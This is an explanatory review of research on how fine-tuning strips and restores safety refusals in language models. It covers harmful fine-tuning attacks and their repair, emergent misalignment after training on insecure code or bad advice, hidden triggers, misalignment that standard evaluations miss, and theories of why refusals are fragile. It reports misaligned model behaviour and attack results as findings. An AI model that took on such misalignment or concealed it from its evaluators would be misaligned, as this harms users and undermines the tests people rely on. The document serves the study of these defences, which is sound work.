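Published work already treats rapid repair as an accepted result. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, cites earlier work as showing that models can recover quickly from malicious fine-tuning, and builds on that finding. But the one-example version did much worse when Li, He and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method in *TRACE*.

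They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the newer Qwen3.5-9B for five epochs, then applied the repair with nearly the same safety example. The table shows the share of replies to harmful requests that a classifier rated safe, so higher is better.

| Training that removed refusals | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 18% → 100% | 3% → 36% |
| 500 harmful examples | 10% → 67% | 5% → 53% |
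| 1,000 harmful examples | 11% → 13% | 2% → 2% |
| Harmful examples and dialogue summaries | 11% → 47% | 2% → 24% |
| Harmful examples and database queries | 20% → 35% | 4% → 7% |
| Harmful examples and mathematics | 12% → 33% | 1% → 40% |

The repair succeeded completely only on Llama after 100 harmful examples, the setting closest to Zhang and colleagues' main result. That success makes it less likely that Li, He and colleagues simply ran the procedure incorrectly. After 1,000 harmful examples, their repair had almost no effect, whereas Zhang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.0% on the same Llama model.

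The number of harmful examples may not be the cause, because the sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 came from three different sources, and Qwen did better after 500 than after 100. The length of the attacker's training could also matter. On Qwen, the share of safe replies after repair fell from 36% to 23% when training on the 100 harmful examples lasted 30 epochs instead of five. Zhang and colleagues don't give the settings of their harmful training, so the damage to their models may have been much lighter.

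Scoring also accounts for some of the difference. For an unrepaired model trained on the 500 harmful examples, the classifier rated at most 10% of replies safe, while a GPT-5.6 model using another rubric counted 58% as refusals. Li, He and colleagues did not score the one-example repair with the second judge, which might have rated it higher. They also had an interest in showing that a competing method falls short. But a stricter standard alone would not explain why the classifier recorded almost no change after 1,000 harmful examples.

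In the rerun, Li, He and colleagues also found that the repair cut the accuracy of one Llama model, which a well-meaning customer had fine-tuned on database queries, from 81% to 19%. In the other eleven settings, accuracy changed by about a percentage point or less. A provider that repaired every customer's model would want to check each one afterward.

Their own method takes far more data. The provider simulates an attack on the base model and, at each stage of the damage, trains a small LoRA patch to restore refusals. The training uses 5,000 harmful prompts, all paired with the same refusal, and 5,000 benign examples. The provider can then add the finished patch to any customer's model without further training. With the patch, all replies were safe in the six settings with purely harmful data, and at least 94% were safe in each of the six mixed settings.

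The patch had to be trained on varied damage. When it was trained only on the final damaged model, 9% of replies were safe, about the same as with no repair. Without the benign examples, the patched model repeated the same words over and over. The repair worked with 5,000 prompts but may need far fewer, since the researchers did not test whether a few hundred would have been enough. They also left wrongful refusals of borderline requests to future work.

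There is therefore good evidence that very few examples can restore refusals lost to fine-tuning on a small amount of ordinary data, and fairly good evidence that they can do so for Llama 3.1 after 100 harmful examples. For heavier attacks, two teams report nearly opposite results.

### The advantage of training last

If removal and restoration both take few examples, a model's behavior depends mainly on which was done last. The log-odds *z* that a model refuses a typical harmful request are positive if it usually refuses and negative if it usually complies. Fine-tuning on refusals continues until refusal is very likely, say *z* = 5, and fine-tuning on harmful answers continues until compliance is very likely, say *z* = −5. The starting point affects how long each takes but has little effect on the final *z*. This is a simplification, since the five rounds of removal and repair had some lasting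 effects.

Safety examples worked better against hidden triggers when they came after the harmful fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues included safety examples in the same run as the harmful ones, and the trigger still worked. Zhang and colleagues added their one safety example after a similar attack, and this reduced Llama's attack success rate with the trigger from 92.7% to 0.0%.

A company that hosts fine-tuning can always run a repair after the customer's training has finished, without reading the customer's data or guessing what the attack was. Zhang and colleagues needed only one or two minutes of computing time per model, and Li, He and colleagues measured 15 seconds for the same repair. If the company lets customers fine-tune a model they have already customized, it has to repeat the repair after every round.

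A business that downloads a model fine-tuned by strangers can also restore refusals before putting it into service, even if it knows nothing about the earlier training. Its customers then use the repaired version, and the strangers cannot train that copy again.

When a model's weights are published, the user does the last round of fine-tuning, and a user who wants the refusals gone will not restore them. For these models, the relevant number is still how many examples it takes to remove refusals.

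## Repeated misalignment and realignment

Fine-tuning can also change how a model answers harmless questions. In 2025, Jan Betley and others trained GPT-4o on insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Other researchers have since reversed this damage by briefly fine-tuning on correct data, and some have switched the same model back and forth between misaligned and aligned behavior. A few good examples seemed to undo thousands of bad ones, whereas refusals usually take fewer examples to remove than to restore. In at least one experiment, this worked partly because the good answers were longer.

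### Bad answers to harmless questions

Betley and others used the term *emergent misalignment* for broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers. Their dataset had 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. A model trained on such data may suggest crimes when someone asks how to earn money quickly. Fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice can have the same effect.

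Researchers usually ask the model a short list of harmless questions many times. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for agreement and above 50 for coherence.

Emergent misalignment is a different failure from answering harmful requests. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also tried StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of misalignment. They give no figures, so this is only weak evidence that refusals stay intact. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't depend on undoing refusal training, and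 is a separate test of how easily fine-tuning reverses a behavior.

### Realigning a model after insecure code

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI started with GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 insecure-code examples and trained it further on secure code. After 35 gradient steps with four examples each, only 0.1% of the model's answers to 44 test prompts were misaligned, representing a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned after 35 steps. Thirty-five batches of four make 140 examples, although the paper gives 120 in the text and 200 in a summary table.

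On a wider set of tests, every kind of bad behavior declined, but some kinds remained above their original levels after 180 steps. The model trained on secure code wrote insecure code less often than the one trained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that correct data from another subject mainly suppresses the broad misbehavior and does less to reverse the original training.

Fewer than 6,000 examples might have been enough, just as a developer might have needed fewer than the million it used. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) provide a better estimate in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 code examples in batches of 128 and tested them at intervals. In the seven runs that produced emergent misalignment, the last test without a significant effect came between steps 8 and 36, depending on the run, or after roughly 1,000 to 4,600 examples.

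Misaligning a model with insecure code thus seems to take more examples than realigning it, though the two teams used different models and tests. The number of gradient steps was similar. Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned within about 40 steps, and Wang and colleagues' model recovered within 35. The example counts differ mostly because Schreiber and Goldstein used 32 times as many examples in each step.

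With other kinds of bad data, removing thousands of examples can make little difference. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and an equal number of ordinary chats. Afterward, 28.5% of the model's coherent answers were misaligned. Deleting half of the bad advice and training for the same number of steps lowered that only to 26.3%.

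### Twelve ways to misalign and twelve to realign

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the good data has to match the bad data. They built 12 datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), with a good and a bad answer to every request. They misaligned a model on the bad answers from one dataset, then trained it on the good answers from one of the 12. They repeated this for every pairing on three models.

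Most of the good datasets reduced misalignment to nearly zero, whichever dataset had caused it. The bad data had a less uniform effect, and misalignment spread most strongly to prompts involving the same task. Misalignment and realignment both used 4,100 examples and the same training settings, so the grid shows that good data works broadly but doesn't show the minimum amount needed.

In a related experiment by Askin and colleagues, models learned from a "teacher" model on ordinary prompts. Aligned teachers brought misaligned models back to nearly their original state, while misaligned teachers passed on only part of their behavior. For Llama 3.1 8B, the misaligned teachers gave misaligned answers 52.1% of the time on average, and the models they taught did so 29.8 to 41.2% of the time, depending on the method. The researchers suggest that realignment may be easier because the models had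 received extensive safety training beforehand. However, the comparison partly favored realignment, because for two of the three methods the researchers had first removed the misaligned teachers' openly misaligned replies.

They also ran a toy experiment in which neither behavior was safer. They trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences. Every task had two valid answers, and they arbitrarily called one of them "aligned". After training the model for 3,000 steps on the aligned answers to all tasks, they trained it for ten steps on the other answer to one task, using at most 160 examples. In one such run, the share of "misaligned" answers to that task rose by 84 to 93 percentage points, even in subjects the ten steps had not covered.

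The toy model had seen both kinds of answer in pretraining, so the short fine-tuning run only had to change which one it gave. The model is far simpler than a chat assistant, but it shows that a small dataset can override much longer training even when harmful behavior is not inherently easier to learn.

### Bad, good, bad

In July 2026, Rao and colleagues published an experiment that switched models between risky and safe training data more than once. They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer from an existing dataset and a safe one that GPT-4o wrote. They trained one model on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. They trained another on the safe answers, then the risky ones, then the safe ones again. They ran the experiment with a very small LoRA adapter, which changes the model in a single direction at one place, and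 with a larger one that covers all the usual layers.

The first round of fine-tuning on risky advice quickly misaligned the model. Safe advice then realigned it within 40 examples, which took the larger adapter five gradient steps. The model stayed aligned when the researchers fine-tuned it on risky advice again. However, starting with safe advice did not prevent the first misalignment.

The protection can't be credited to 40 examples, so this result doesn't show that a little good data both repairs a model and protects it. In the run whose gradients Rao and colleagues plot, the good phase continued for about 700 steps, so the model had probably seen thousands of safe answers before the second round of bad ones.

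### When the answers were equally long

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. They repeated the experiment with safe answers about as long as the risky ones, and this time they could misalign the realigned model again. They got similar results with bad medical advice.

The control is strong evidence against lasting protection, but its effect on the speed of realignment is less clear. In the abstract, Rao and colleagues write that rapid realignment "largely" disappears once lengths are matched. In the results section, they emphasize only that the second misalignment now succeeds, and they report the rates as curves without exact figures.

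Length can matter because a model learns from an answer piece by piece. For a reply *a* made of *L* words or word fragments, the loss on one example is

$$-\log p(a \mid s,u) = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(a_t \mid s,u,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

An answer that is twice as long gives the model twice as many words to imitate, but it still counts as one example. The model may also learn a long, careful style that carries over to the test questions. Rao and colleagues did not determine which of these effects explains their result.

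Comparing datasets only by their number of examples can make a superficial difference between them look like fast or lasting repair. Comparisons between harmful examples and refusals have the same problem. A refusal is often one sentence, while a harmful answer can run to several paragraphs, so ten refusals may contain much less text than ten harmful answers. None of the main comparisons of removal with restoration matched the lengths.

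Rao and colleagues' evidence is narrow. They used one model and mostly one subject, and scored each saved version on eight questions, with 50 answers to each. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and others had picked those eight questions after seeing the answers. The original misaligned GPT-4o gave bad answers to them 20% of the time, compared with 6% for 48 questions chosen in advance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that questions from the original study almost always produced the most misalignment. Questions chosen this way are good for detecting a change but exaggerate how common bad answers are.

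The scores also came from a single judge, GPT-4o-mini. If it rated longer answers as better aligned, that could have produced some of the apparent repair. Emergent misalignment also doesn't occur in every model. Insecure code caused it consistently in only two of the 12 open models Schreiber and Goldstein tested, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

### Fast repair with matched lengths

Epifano's experiments suggest that answer length alone doesn't explain why realignment is fairly fast. He took the Qwen model misaligned by bad medical advice and trained it for another 107 steps on 1,712 examples. In one version, these were corrected answers to some of the original questions, which another model wrote at about the length of the bad ones. In the other versions, they were correct answers to different medical questions, or ordinary chats with answers of similar length.

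| Further training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Corrected answers to the original questions | 2.4% |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |
| Ordinary chats | 14.9% |

The misaligning run had taken 857 steps, and an eighth as much training reversed most of the misalignment. The difference between medical answers and ordinary chats suggests that the content of the medical answers caused much of the recovery. But ordinary chats alone removed nearly half of the misalignment, so some of the recovery doesn't require corrections.

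These results are better supported than Rao and colleagues' because Epifano used 56 questions, three training runs for each version and three judges, who largely agreed. They don't confirm the figure of 40 examples, because he tried only one amount. The repaired models' medical answers also scored more than ten points lower than the original model's on a 100-point scale. Epifano did not test whether the repair would last.

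### Is the second misalignment easier?

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* tests whether realignment lasts, and its results suggest that it does not protect a model from becoming misaligned again. The researchers used pretrained models with 2 to 8 billion parameters that had learned to follow instructions but had received no safety training from the team. They trained each on bad advice for different lengths of time, then on good advice until the rate of misaligned answers was within three percentage points of its starting level. When they trained the models on bad advice again, those that had spent longest on it the first time became misaligned fastest.

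*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* does not mention matching the lengths of good and bad answers. Still, all the models compared learned from the same two kinds of data, so a difference in length can't easily explain why a longer first round of training sped up the second. The effect also ran in the other direction, since models with more safety training at the start relearned safe replies faster after losing them.

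The apparently repaired models still showed an effect of the bad advice, which a standard test of behavior would miss. After 1,024 steps of training on bad advice and a return to normal behavior, the smallest model assigned each word of the bad answers a probability about 20% higher, on average, than it had at the start. This figure is calculated from the published log-probabilities.

Fine-tuning a model on harmless tasks before fine-tuning it on misaligning data gives mixed protection. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training a model to recognize its own writing gave the most consistent protection, but training on correct medical answers worked better for one model later trained on risky financial advice.

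Standard questions can also miss misalignment that remains in particular contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary helpful chats. After 10,000 chats, the model gave almost no bad answers to the usual eight questions. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code, similar to the insecure-code training data, 0.41% of its answers were bad. That rate is low, but it is about ten times the rate without the prompt, and the original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

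Mixing the two kinds of data in one run hid far more misalignment. With 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chats, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the plain questions were misaligned, compared with 22.3% under the coding prompt. Even a model trained on a mixture with only 10% ordinary chats passed the plain test. As with hidden triggers in refusal training, the good data worked better after the bad data than alongside it. A small number of good examples can appear sufficient because the test questions don't look like the bad training data.

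### Smaller gradients on good answers

Rao and colleagues also found that the gradient was generally smaller during training on safe advice than on risky advice. A gradual decline over training can't fully explain the difference, because the safe phase came between two risky ones. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model may resist misalignment and return more easily to good answers.

That reading is plausible because Qwen's developers had already trained the model to give sensible advice. Safe answers were probably closer to what it would have written anyway, so each batch required less change to the model.

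Longer answers could produce the same pattern, however. Suppose that training averages the loss over the *N* words in a batch and that the gradient varies independently from word to word. Its expected squared size is then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat g \rVert^2 \approx \lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

Here μ is the gradient averaged over all the data and σ² is the variation between words. Longer answers increase *N*, which shrinks the second term even if the good and bad answers are equally hard to learn. Rao and colleagues don't say whether they measured these gradients before or after matching the answers' lengths.

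A small gradient also doesn't mean that a change in behavior needs few steps. Because Adam rescales gradients, small ones can move the weights about as far as large ones. The size of a gradient reflects how much a batch changes the probabilities of its own answers, whereas emergent misalignment concerns answers to other questions. To learn which direction is easier, researchers would have to train on good and bad answers of equal length and count the steps until the model's behavior changes on new questions.

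## Theories of why small datasets undo larger ones

A theory of the imbalance has to explain both why a few harmful examples remove refusals and why a few safety examples can sometimes restore them. The best-known theory, elasticity, suggests why refusals are lost but doesn't easily explain why so few examples can bring them back. Newer accounts apply to any behavior a model has learned, so they don't explain why safety in particular would be easy to lose.

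### Prediction as compression

Elasticity is the proposed tendency of a fine-tuned model to revert toward what it learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues derived it in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024, published at ACL 2025) by treating a language model as a program for compressing text.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. If the model gives the next word a probability *p*, a standard coding method can store that word in about −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit for a probability of one half and almost seven bits for a probability of 1%. Training lowers this number, so a dataset takes fewer bits to store when the model fits it better. The *compression rate* γ is the compressed length of a dataset divided by its original length.

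Datasets differ in how compressible they are, so Ji and colleagues use a normalized rate:

$$\tilde\gamma_i = \log M_i - \gamma_i$$

They picture each dataset as a tree that branches at every symbol, and assume that a model can learn the tree only down to a certain depth, which grows with the model's size. *M* is the number of endpoints at that depth. Log *M* is roughly the space needed to store a response if all responses were equally likely, so the normalized rate is roughly how much space is saved by knowing the dataset.

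### A factor of ten thousand

The theorem covers three datasets: a very large one for pretraining, a smaller one for alignment, and a still smaller disturbance, such as a customer's fine-tuning data. Let *k* be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data, and *l* the size of the disturbance divided by the size of the alignment data. For large *k* and small *l*, Ji and colleagues derive

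$$\frac{d\tilde\gamma_{\text{align}}}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\tilde\gamma_{\text{pretrain}}}{dl}\right)$$

The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the disturbance grows, the fit to the alignment data changes about *k* times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, fine-tuning that raises the model's loss by 0.00001 bits per symbol on pretraining text should raise it by about 0.1 bits per symbol on alignment text. The model would write as fluently as before while its refusals deteriorated, which is roughly what happens in the attacks.

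Ji and colleagues compare the effects of pretraining and alignment data to two springs joined end to end, with stiffness representing dataset size. Pulling on the pair puts the same force on both springs, so each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times larger than the alignment dataset, the alignment spring stretches by a meter when the pretraining spring stretches by a tenth of a millimeter.

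The spring analogy can mislead, because a spring returns by itself when released, while a model's weights stay where training leaves them. The "pull" toward pretraining can only mean that further training, on many kinds of data, tends to move the model in that direction.

### Problems with the theorem

The theorem assumes that one model learns all three datasets together, so the order of training doesn't matter. But developers train in sequence, and the latest data has a large influence on behavior. In a joint mixture of a billion pretraining examples, 100,000 alignment examples and ten harmful ones, the harmful examples would be about one part in a hundred million and would hardly affect the model. The theorem gives the ratio between two changes but not the size of either, so it can't be used to predict whether ten examples are enough to undo alignment.

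Ji and colleagues also assume that the probabilities in all three datasets follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution and are independent of each other. They call the choice of distribution their theory's main limitation. The independence assumption seems at least as doubtful for an attack, since harmful examples can contain the same requests as safety examples but with the opposite replies, and the theorem has no term for this contradiction.

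Even the direction of the change is uncertain. By the definition of the normalized rate, a higher value means better compression, but Ji and colleagues write that a lower value is better. Their theorem has both rates rising as the disturbance grows. Under the definition, that would mean the disturbance *improves* the fit to the alignment data. The proof also drops some terms that are as large as its result for the pretraining data. With those terms restored, the same integrals give, for large *k*,

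$$\frac{d\tilde\gamma_{\text{align}}}{dl} \approx \frac{C}{k}, \qquad \frac{d\tilde\gamma_{\text{pretrain}}}{dl} \approx -\frac{C}{k^2}$$

with the same positive constant *C* in both. The factor of *k* survives, but unrelated data now slightly helps the alignment fit and harms the pretraining fit even less. (Adding independent data flattens the mixture, which benefits a dataset that the mixture otherwise neglects.) The mathematics therefore supports the size ratio without showing that fine-tuning damages alignment. That part of the theory has to rest on experiments.

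### Two experiments on elasticity

Ji and colleagues first tested *resistance*, the idea that returning a model to an earlier stage of training is easier than moving it to a later one. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama models on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a version after each part. They then had each version answer new prompts and trained the versions on one another's answers.

Training a later version of a model on an earlier version's answers ended with a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of versions. On safety data, Llama2-7B had a loss of 0.2730 going from the second version back to the first and 0.2809 going forward, a difference of about 3%. Across all the comparisons, the difference ranged from 0.1% to 30%.

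The consistency is impressive, but it is in training loss rather than the number of examples, and loss also depends on how predictable the target text is. If the less-trained versions wrote simpler answers, any model would reach a lower loss on them. The first saved version had also already gone through a third of the fine-tuning, so returning to it is not the same as returning to the pretrained model.

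The experiment on *rebound* tests the effect of example counts more directly. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. Scores dropped steeply over the first unsafe examples, then leveled off. The same pattern appeared with film reviews, where positive reviews replaced the safe replies and negative reviews replaced the unsafe ones.

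A model that starts higher has further to fall, which might explain why it drops faster but not why it finishes lower. The lower finish is the paper's best evidence for something like a rebound. Ji and colleagues interpret the leveling off as the model approaching its pretrained state.

They also report that the effect grew with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pretraining, from 2 to 3 trillion words or word fragments. Elasticity predicts the second trend, because more pretraining data means a larger *k*. But bigger and better-trained models may simply learn more from each new example, whatever its content. One of their follow-up tests fits this simpler explanation. When they trained on negative film reviews first and positive ones second, the rebound appeared again and grew with model size.

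### Do models move back toward pretraining?

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the movement more directly. They took 15,000 harmless instruction examples and computed the gradient each produced in an aligned model. Then they fine-tuned the model on either the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 near the median, or 3,000 chosen at random. The distances in the table are KL divergences, which measure how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities are from those of the pretrained or the aligned model.

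| Model and examples | Attack success rate | Distance from pretrained | Distance from aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, median gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, median gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

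In both families, the models that lost the most safety were the closest to the pretrained model. This supports elasticity, though the Llama models remained much closer to their aligned starting point than to the pretrained model.

The movement may also have more to do with style than with safety. According to Bach and colleagues, the examples with large gradients mostly called for short answers, which an aligned chat model rarely gives. Learning to answer briefly undoes part of a chat model's training whether or not refusals are involved. The researchers also found that the large gradients pointed from the aligned weights back toward the pretrained ones slightly more than the median gradients did, but only in some of the final layer's weights, and the correlations were modest (0.18 to 0.41).

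### Why repairs are a problem for elasticity

In several experiments, one to ten safety examples restored a model's refusals, with about as much training as the damage had taken, or less. These results conflict with the theory that fine-tuning tends to move a model back toward its pretrained behavior. That tendency would help an attack and hinder a repair, so restoring refusals should be slow. The conflict is less clear after heavier attacks, where two teams disagree about whether a quick repair works.

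A defender of elasticity could answer that the attack never fully returned the model to its original state. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* supports this. Researchers trained Gemma-2-2B on safe replies, then on unsafe ones until its safety rate was back at the starting level. The model still gave each word of the safe replies a higher probability than it had before any safety training. The difference averaged about 26% with 128 steps of safety training and about 40% with 1,024, as calculated from the published log-probabilities. Some of this difference may reflect memory of the replies' style rather than of refusing. Still, repairing such a model involves relearning, unlike the original safety training.

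This answer supports only the weaker claim that a small dataset brings back a model's earlier behavior, not that it returns the model to its pretrained state.

The spring analogy suggests a better reply, which is that the theory itself predicts quick repairs. If alignment used 100,000 examples and the attack used 100, the attack data is the softest spring. Any further disturbance should then damage the model's fit to the harmful examples about 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the safety examples.

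The reply also implies two testable predictions. First, a model attacked with 1,000 examples should be harder to repair than one attacked with 100, and the evidence for this is split in the same way as before. Second, ordinary fine-tuning after an attack should restore some refusals, even without safety examples. Epifano found that fine-tuning on ordinary chats partly reversed emergent misalignment, but that is a different failure from the loss of refusals.

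If the reply is right, elasticity is a general rule that a model loses the effects of its smallest training dataset first, and it isn't specific to pretraining or safety. Ji and colleagues' formal definition already allows this, since it only requires that a much smaller dataset can reverse a larger one's effect on a model.

### A pull without a preferred direction

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* derives a rebound from the gradient itself, without comparing the sizes of datasets. The simplest case has one prompt and two possible one-word replies. The model refuses with probability *s*, and a share *q* of the training examples are refusals. One small step with learning rate η then changes *s* by about

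$$\Delta s \approx \eta\, s(1-s)\,\big[\underbrace{(2q-1)}_{\text{driving force}} + \underbrace{(1-2s)}_{\text{rebound force}}\big]$$

The driving force comes from the data and the rebound force from the model's current behavior. For a model that refuses 95% of the time, the rebound force is −0.9. Training on harmful examples adds a driving force of −1, for a total of −1.9, while training on more refusals adds +1, for a total of 0.1. A harmful example therefore moves this model 19 times as far as another refusal example does.

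This would explain much of the imbalance in example counts. Once a model refuses almost everything harmful, another thousand refusal examples change it little but still count toward the developer's total. An attacker starts with the examples that teach the model the most.

The same applies to anyone repairing the model afterward. For a model that refuses 5% of the time, safety examples produce a total of +1.9. Swapping refusal and compliance changes only the sign of the formula. In this simple case, the rebound force also pulls toward even odds, whatever the pretrained model's odds were. Real replies have many words, and training on one example affects how the model replies to the prompts in others, so the symmetry may not be exact in practice.

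The full formula also predicts a stronger rebound when the trained replies are more uniform. The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B with four sets of safety examples that shared the same prompts. The replies ranged from a single fixed sentence to refusals in ten writing styles. The models started from equal safety rates, but those trained on more uniform replies lost their safety faster, whether the next dataset was harmful or the benign Alpaca dataset. Since every set had the same number of prompts, the count alone did not determine how long the refusals lasted. By the same logic, an attack with very uniform harmful answers should be easier to repair, but the experiment didn't test this.

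### Behavior changes before its basis does

A model may stop doing something long before it loses the ability. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, using small models trained on an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, each symbol in the grammar had six interchangeable expansions, and they then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only three of the six.

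The models quickly stopped producing the deleted expansions, but when one appeared earlier in a sequence, they could still use it to predict what came next. That ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

Luo and colleagues explain the gap by how weights move under Adam. If every step goes in the same direction, a weight moves about η*T* in *T* steps, where η is the learning rate. If the steps go back and forth at random, it moves only about η√*T*. Moving 100η takes 100 steps in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Training on the data consistently moves the weights away from the unwanted behavior, while the underlying ability degrades only through random drift.

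Experiments with different learning rates (η) matched this explanation. The time until the behavior disappeared scaled as 1/η, and the time until the ability declined scaled as 1/η². The researchers also altered the loss so that it no longer pushed against expansions the model had already stopped producing. The ability still declined on the same schedule, which suggests that random drift was the cause.

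They found the same order of events in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before the hundredth step of fine-tuning. If French was added back to the training data around that time, the model could write French again immediately. After longer training on English alone, it relearned French much less readily.

This account explains why refusals can be both removed and restored quickly. Safety training may suppress harmful answers without removing what supports them, so an attacker can bring them back quickly. A short attack may suppress refusals in the same way, so a defender can quickly restore them. The account also predicts that repair gets harder as the attack gets longer. Li, He and colleagues saw this on Qwen3.5, though Guo and colleagues' repair still worked after long harmless fine-tuning.

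Results about grammar may not apply to refusals. Luo and colleagues' models never trained on anything that contradicted the deleted expansions, whereas an attack trains a model to comply instead of refuse. In tests on Qwen2.5-Coder, a larger public model, the two timescales appeared only in limited cases.

### How harmless training could bend toward refusals

Fine-tuning on harmful examples weakens refusals because it trains the model directly against them. Fine-tuning on harmless data, such as mathematics problems, can also weaken refusals, and this needs another explanation. Chance is a poor explanation because a random update would change the model very little in any small set of directions. If refusals depend on 1,000 of the directions in which a model with seven billion weights can move, only about one seven-millionth of the update's squared length would lie in those directions.

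Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose that harmless training does start out by missing the sensitive directions, and then turns toward them. Their *alignment instability condition* has three parts:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** A small number of directions in the weights has a strong effect on the safe replies, and the rest have almost none.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The first gradient of the new task has almost no component in the sensitive directions.
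- **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the gradient changes, and the change has a component in the sensitive directions of at least a certain size, γ. (This γ has nothing to do with compression.)

Let *g* be the gradient of the new task at the start and *t* the training time. The path of the weights is then approximately

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

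Under the second condition, the term in *t* does not move the model in the sensitive directions. The *t*² term, which describes how the path curves, does move it in those directions under the third condition. Near the aligned model, damage to the safe replies grows with the square of this movement, so it grows as *t*⁴ and is at least about γ²*t*⁴/8. Training for twice as long would do 16 times the damage, which could look like a sudden collapse because there is so little damage early on.

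The argument for the fourth-power law has two weaknesses. One of its theorems leaves an error that grows with the cube of the distance traveled, and early in training a term in *t*³ outweighs one in *t*⁴. Springer and colleagues also did not measure the curvature coupling, because doing so required too much computation.

One study measured how far fine-tuning moved the weights in the sensitive directions, which it estimated from 100 safe replies. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had another model rate the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. With full-parameter fine-tuning, the rating of Llama-3.2-3B rose from 1.11 to 1.38 after 100 mathematics problems, to 3.65 after bad medical advice and to 4.51 after openly harmful examples. Datasets that did more damage mostly moved the weights further in the sensitive directions. An exception was 100 Alpaca examples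 chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data, which raised the rating to 3.70 with no clear excess movement in those directions. The relationship did not hold with LoRA.

These results link damage to movement in certain directions, but they don't show that curvature caused the movement. A training path that followed those directions from the first step would give the same measurement.

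Springer and colleagues define the condition for any "skill" that the model has learned as well as it can, not just for safety. Such skills could include translating or, after an attack, answering harmful requests. To explain why refusals are more fragile than other abilities, they would have to show that refusals have sharper sensitive directions or stronger coupling, but they estimated the sensitive directions only for safe replies.

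The geometric account predicts that deliberately restoring safety is faster than losing it by accident, as Guo and colleagues found in their experiments. An aligned model's fit to the safe replies is at a peak, so small changes to its weights barely reduce that fit. Once a model has been damaged and moved away from the peak, training on refusals improves the fit from the first step.

### Misaligned after one gradient step

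Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that, under mild conditions, a network that never gives a forbidden answer has a counterpart with exactly the same outputs that gives one after a single gradient step. This holds for any set of forbidden answers and any training data, however harmless. Before that step, no test based only on outputs can tell the two networks apart, even with unlimited questions.

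Networks with different weights can compute the same function but respond differently to training. A network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another returns the input unchanged whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 100 and 0.01. But one training step on a single example, with input 1, target 0, half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.001, affects the two versions very differently, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. In the first, both weights fall to 0.999 and the output becomes 0.998. In the second, the small weight falls from 0.01 to −0.09 and the output becomes −9.

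Bakman and colleagues do the same with matrices in the last layer of a large network. With enough spare weights, they can choose the matrices so that the jump lands on a particular forbidden answer. The number of forbidden answers they can hide this way grows in proportion to the number of spare weights.

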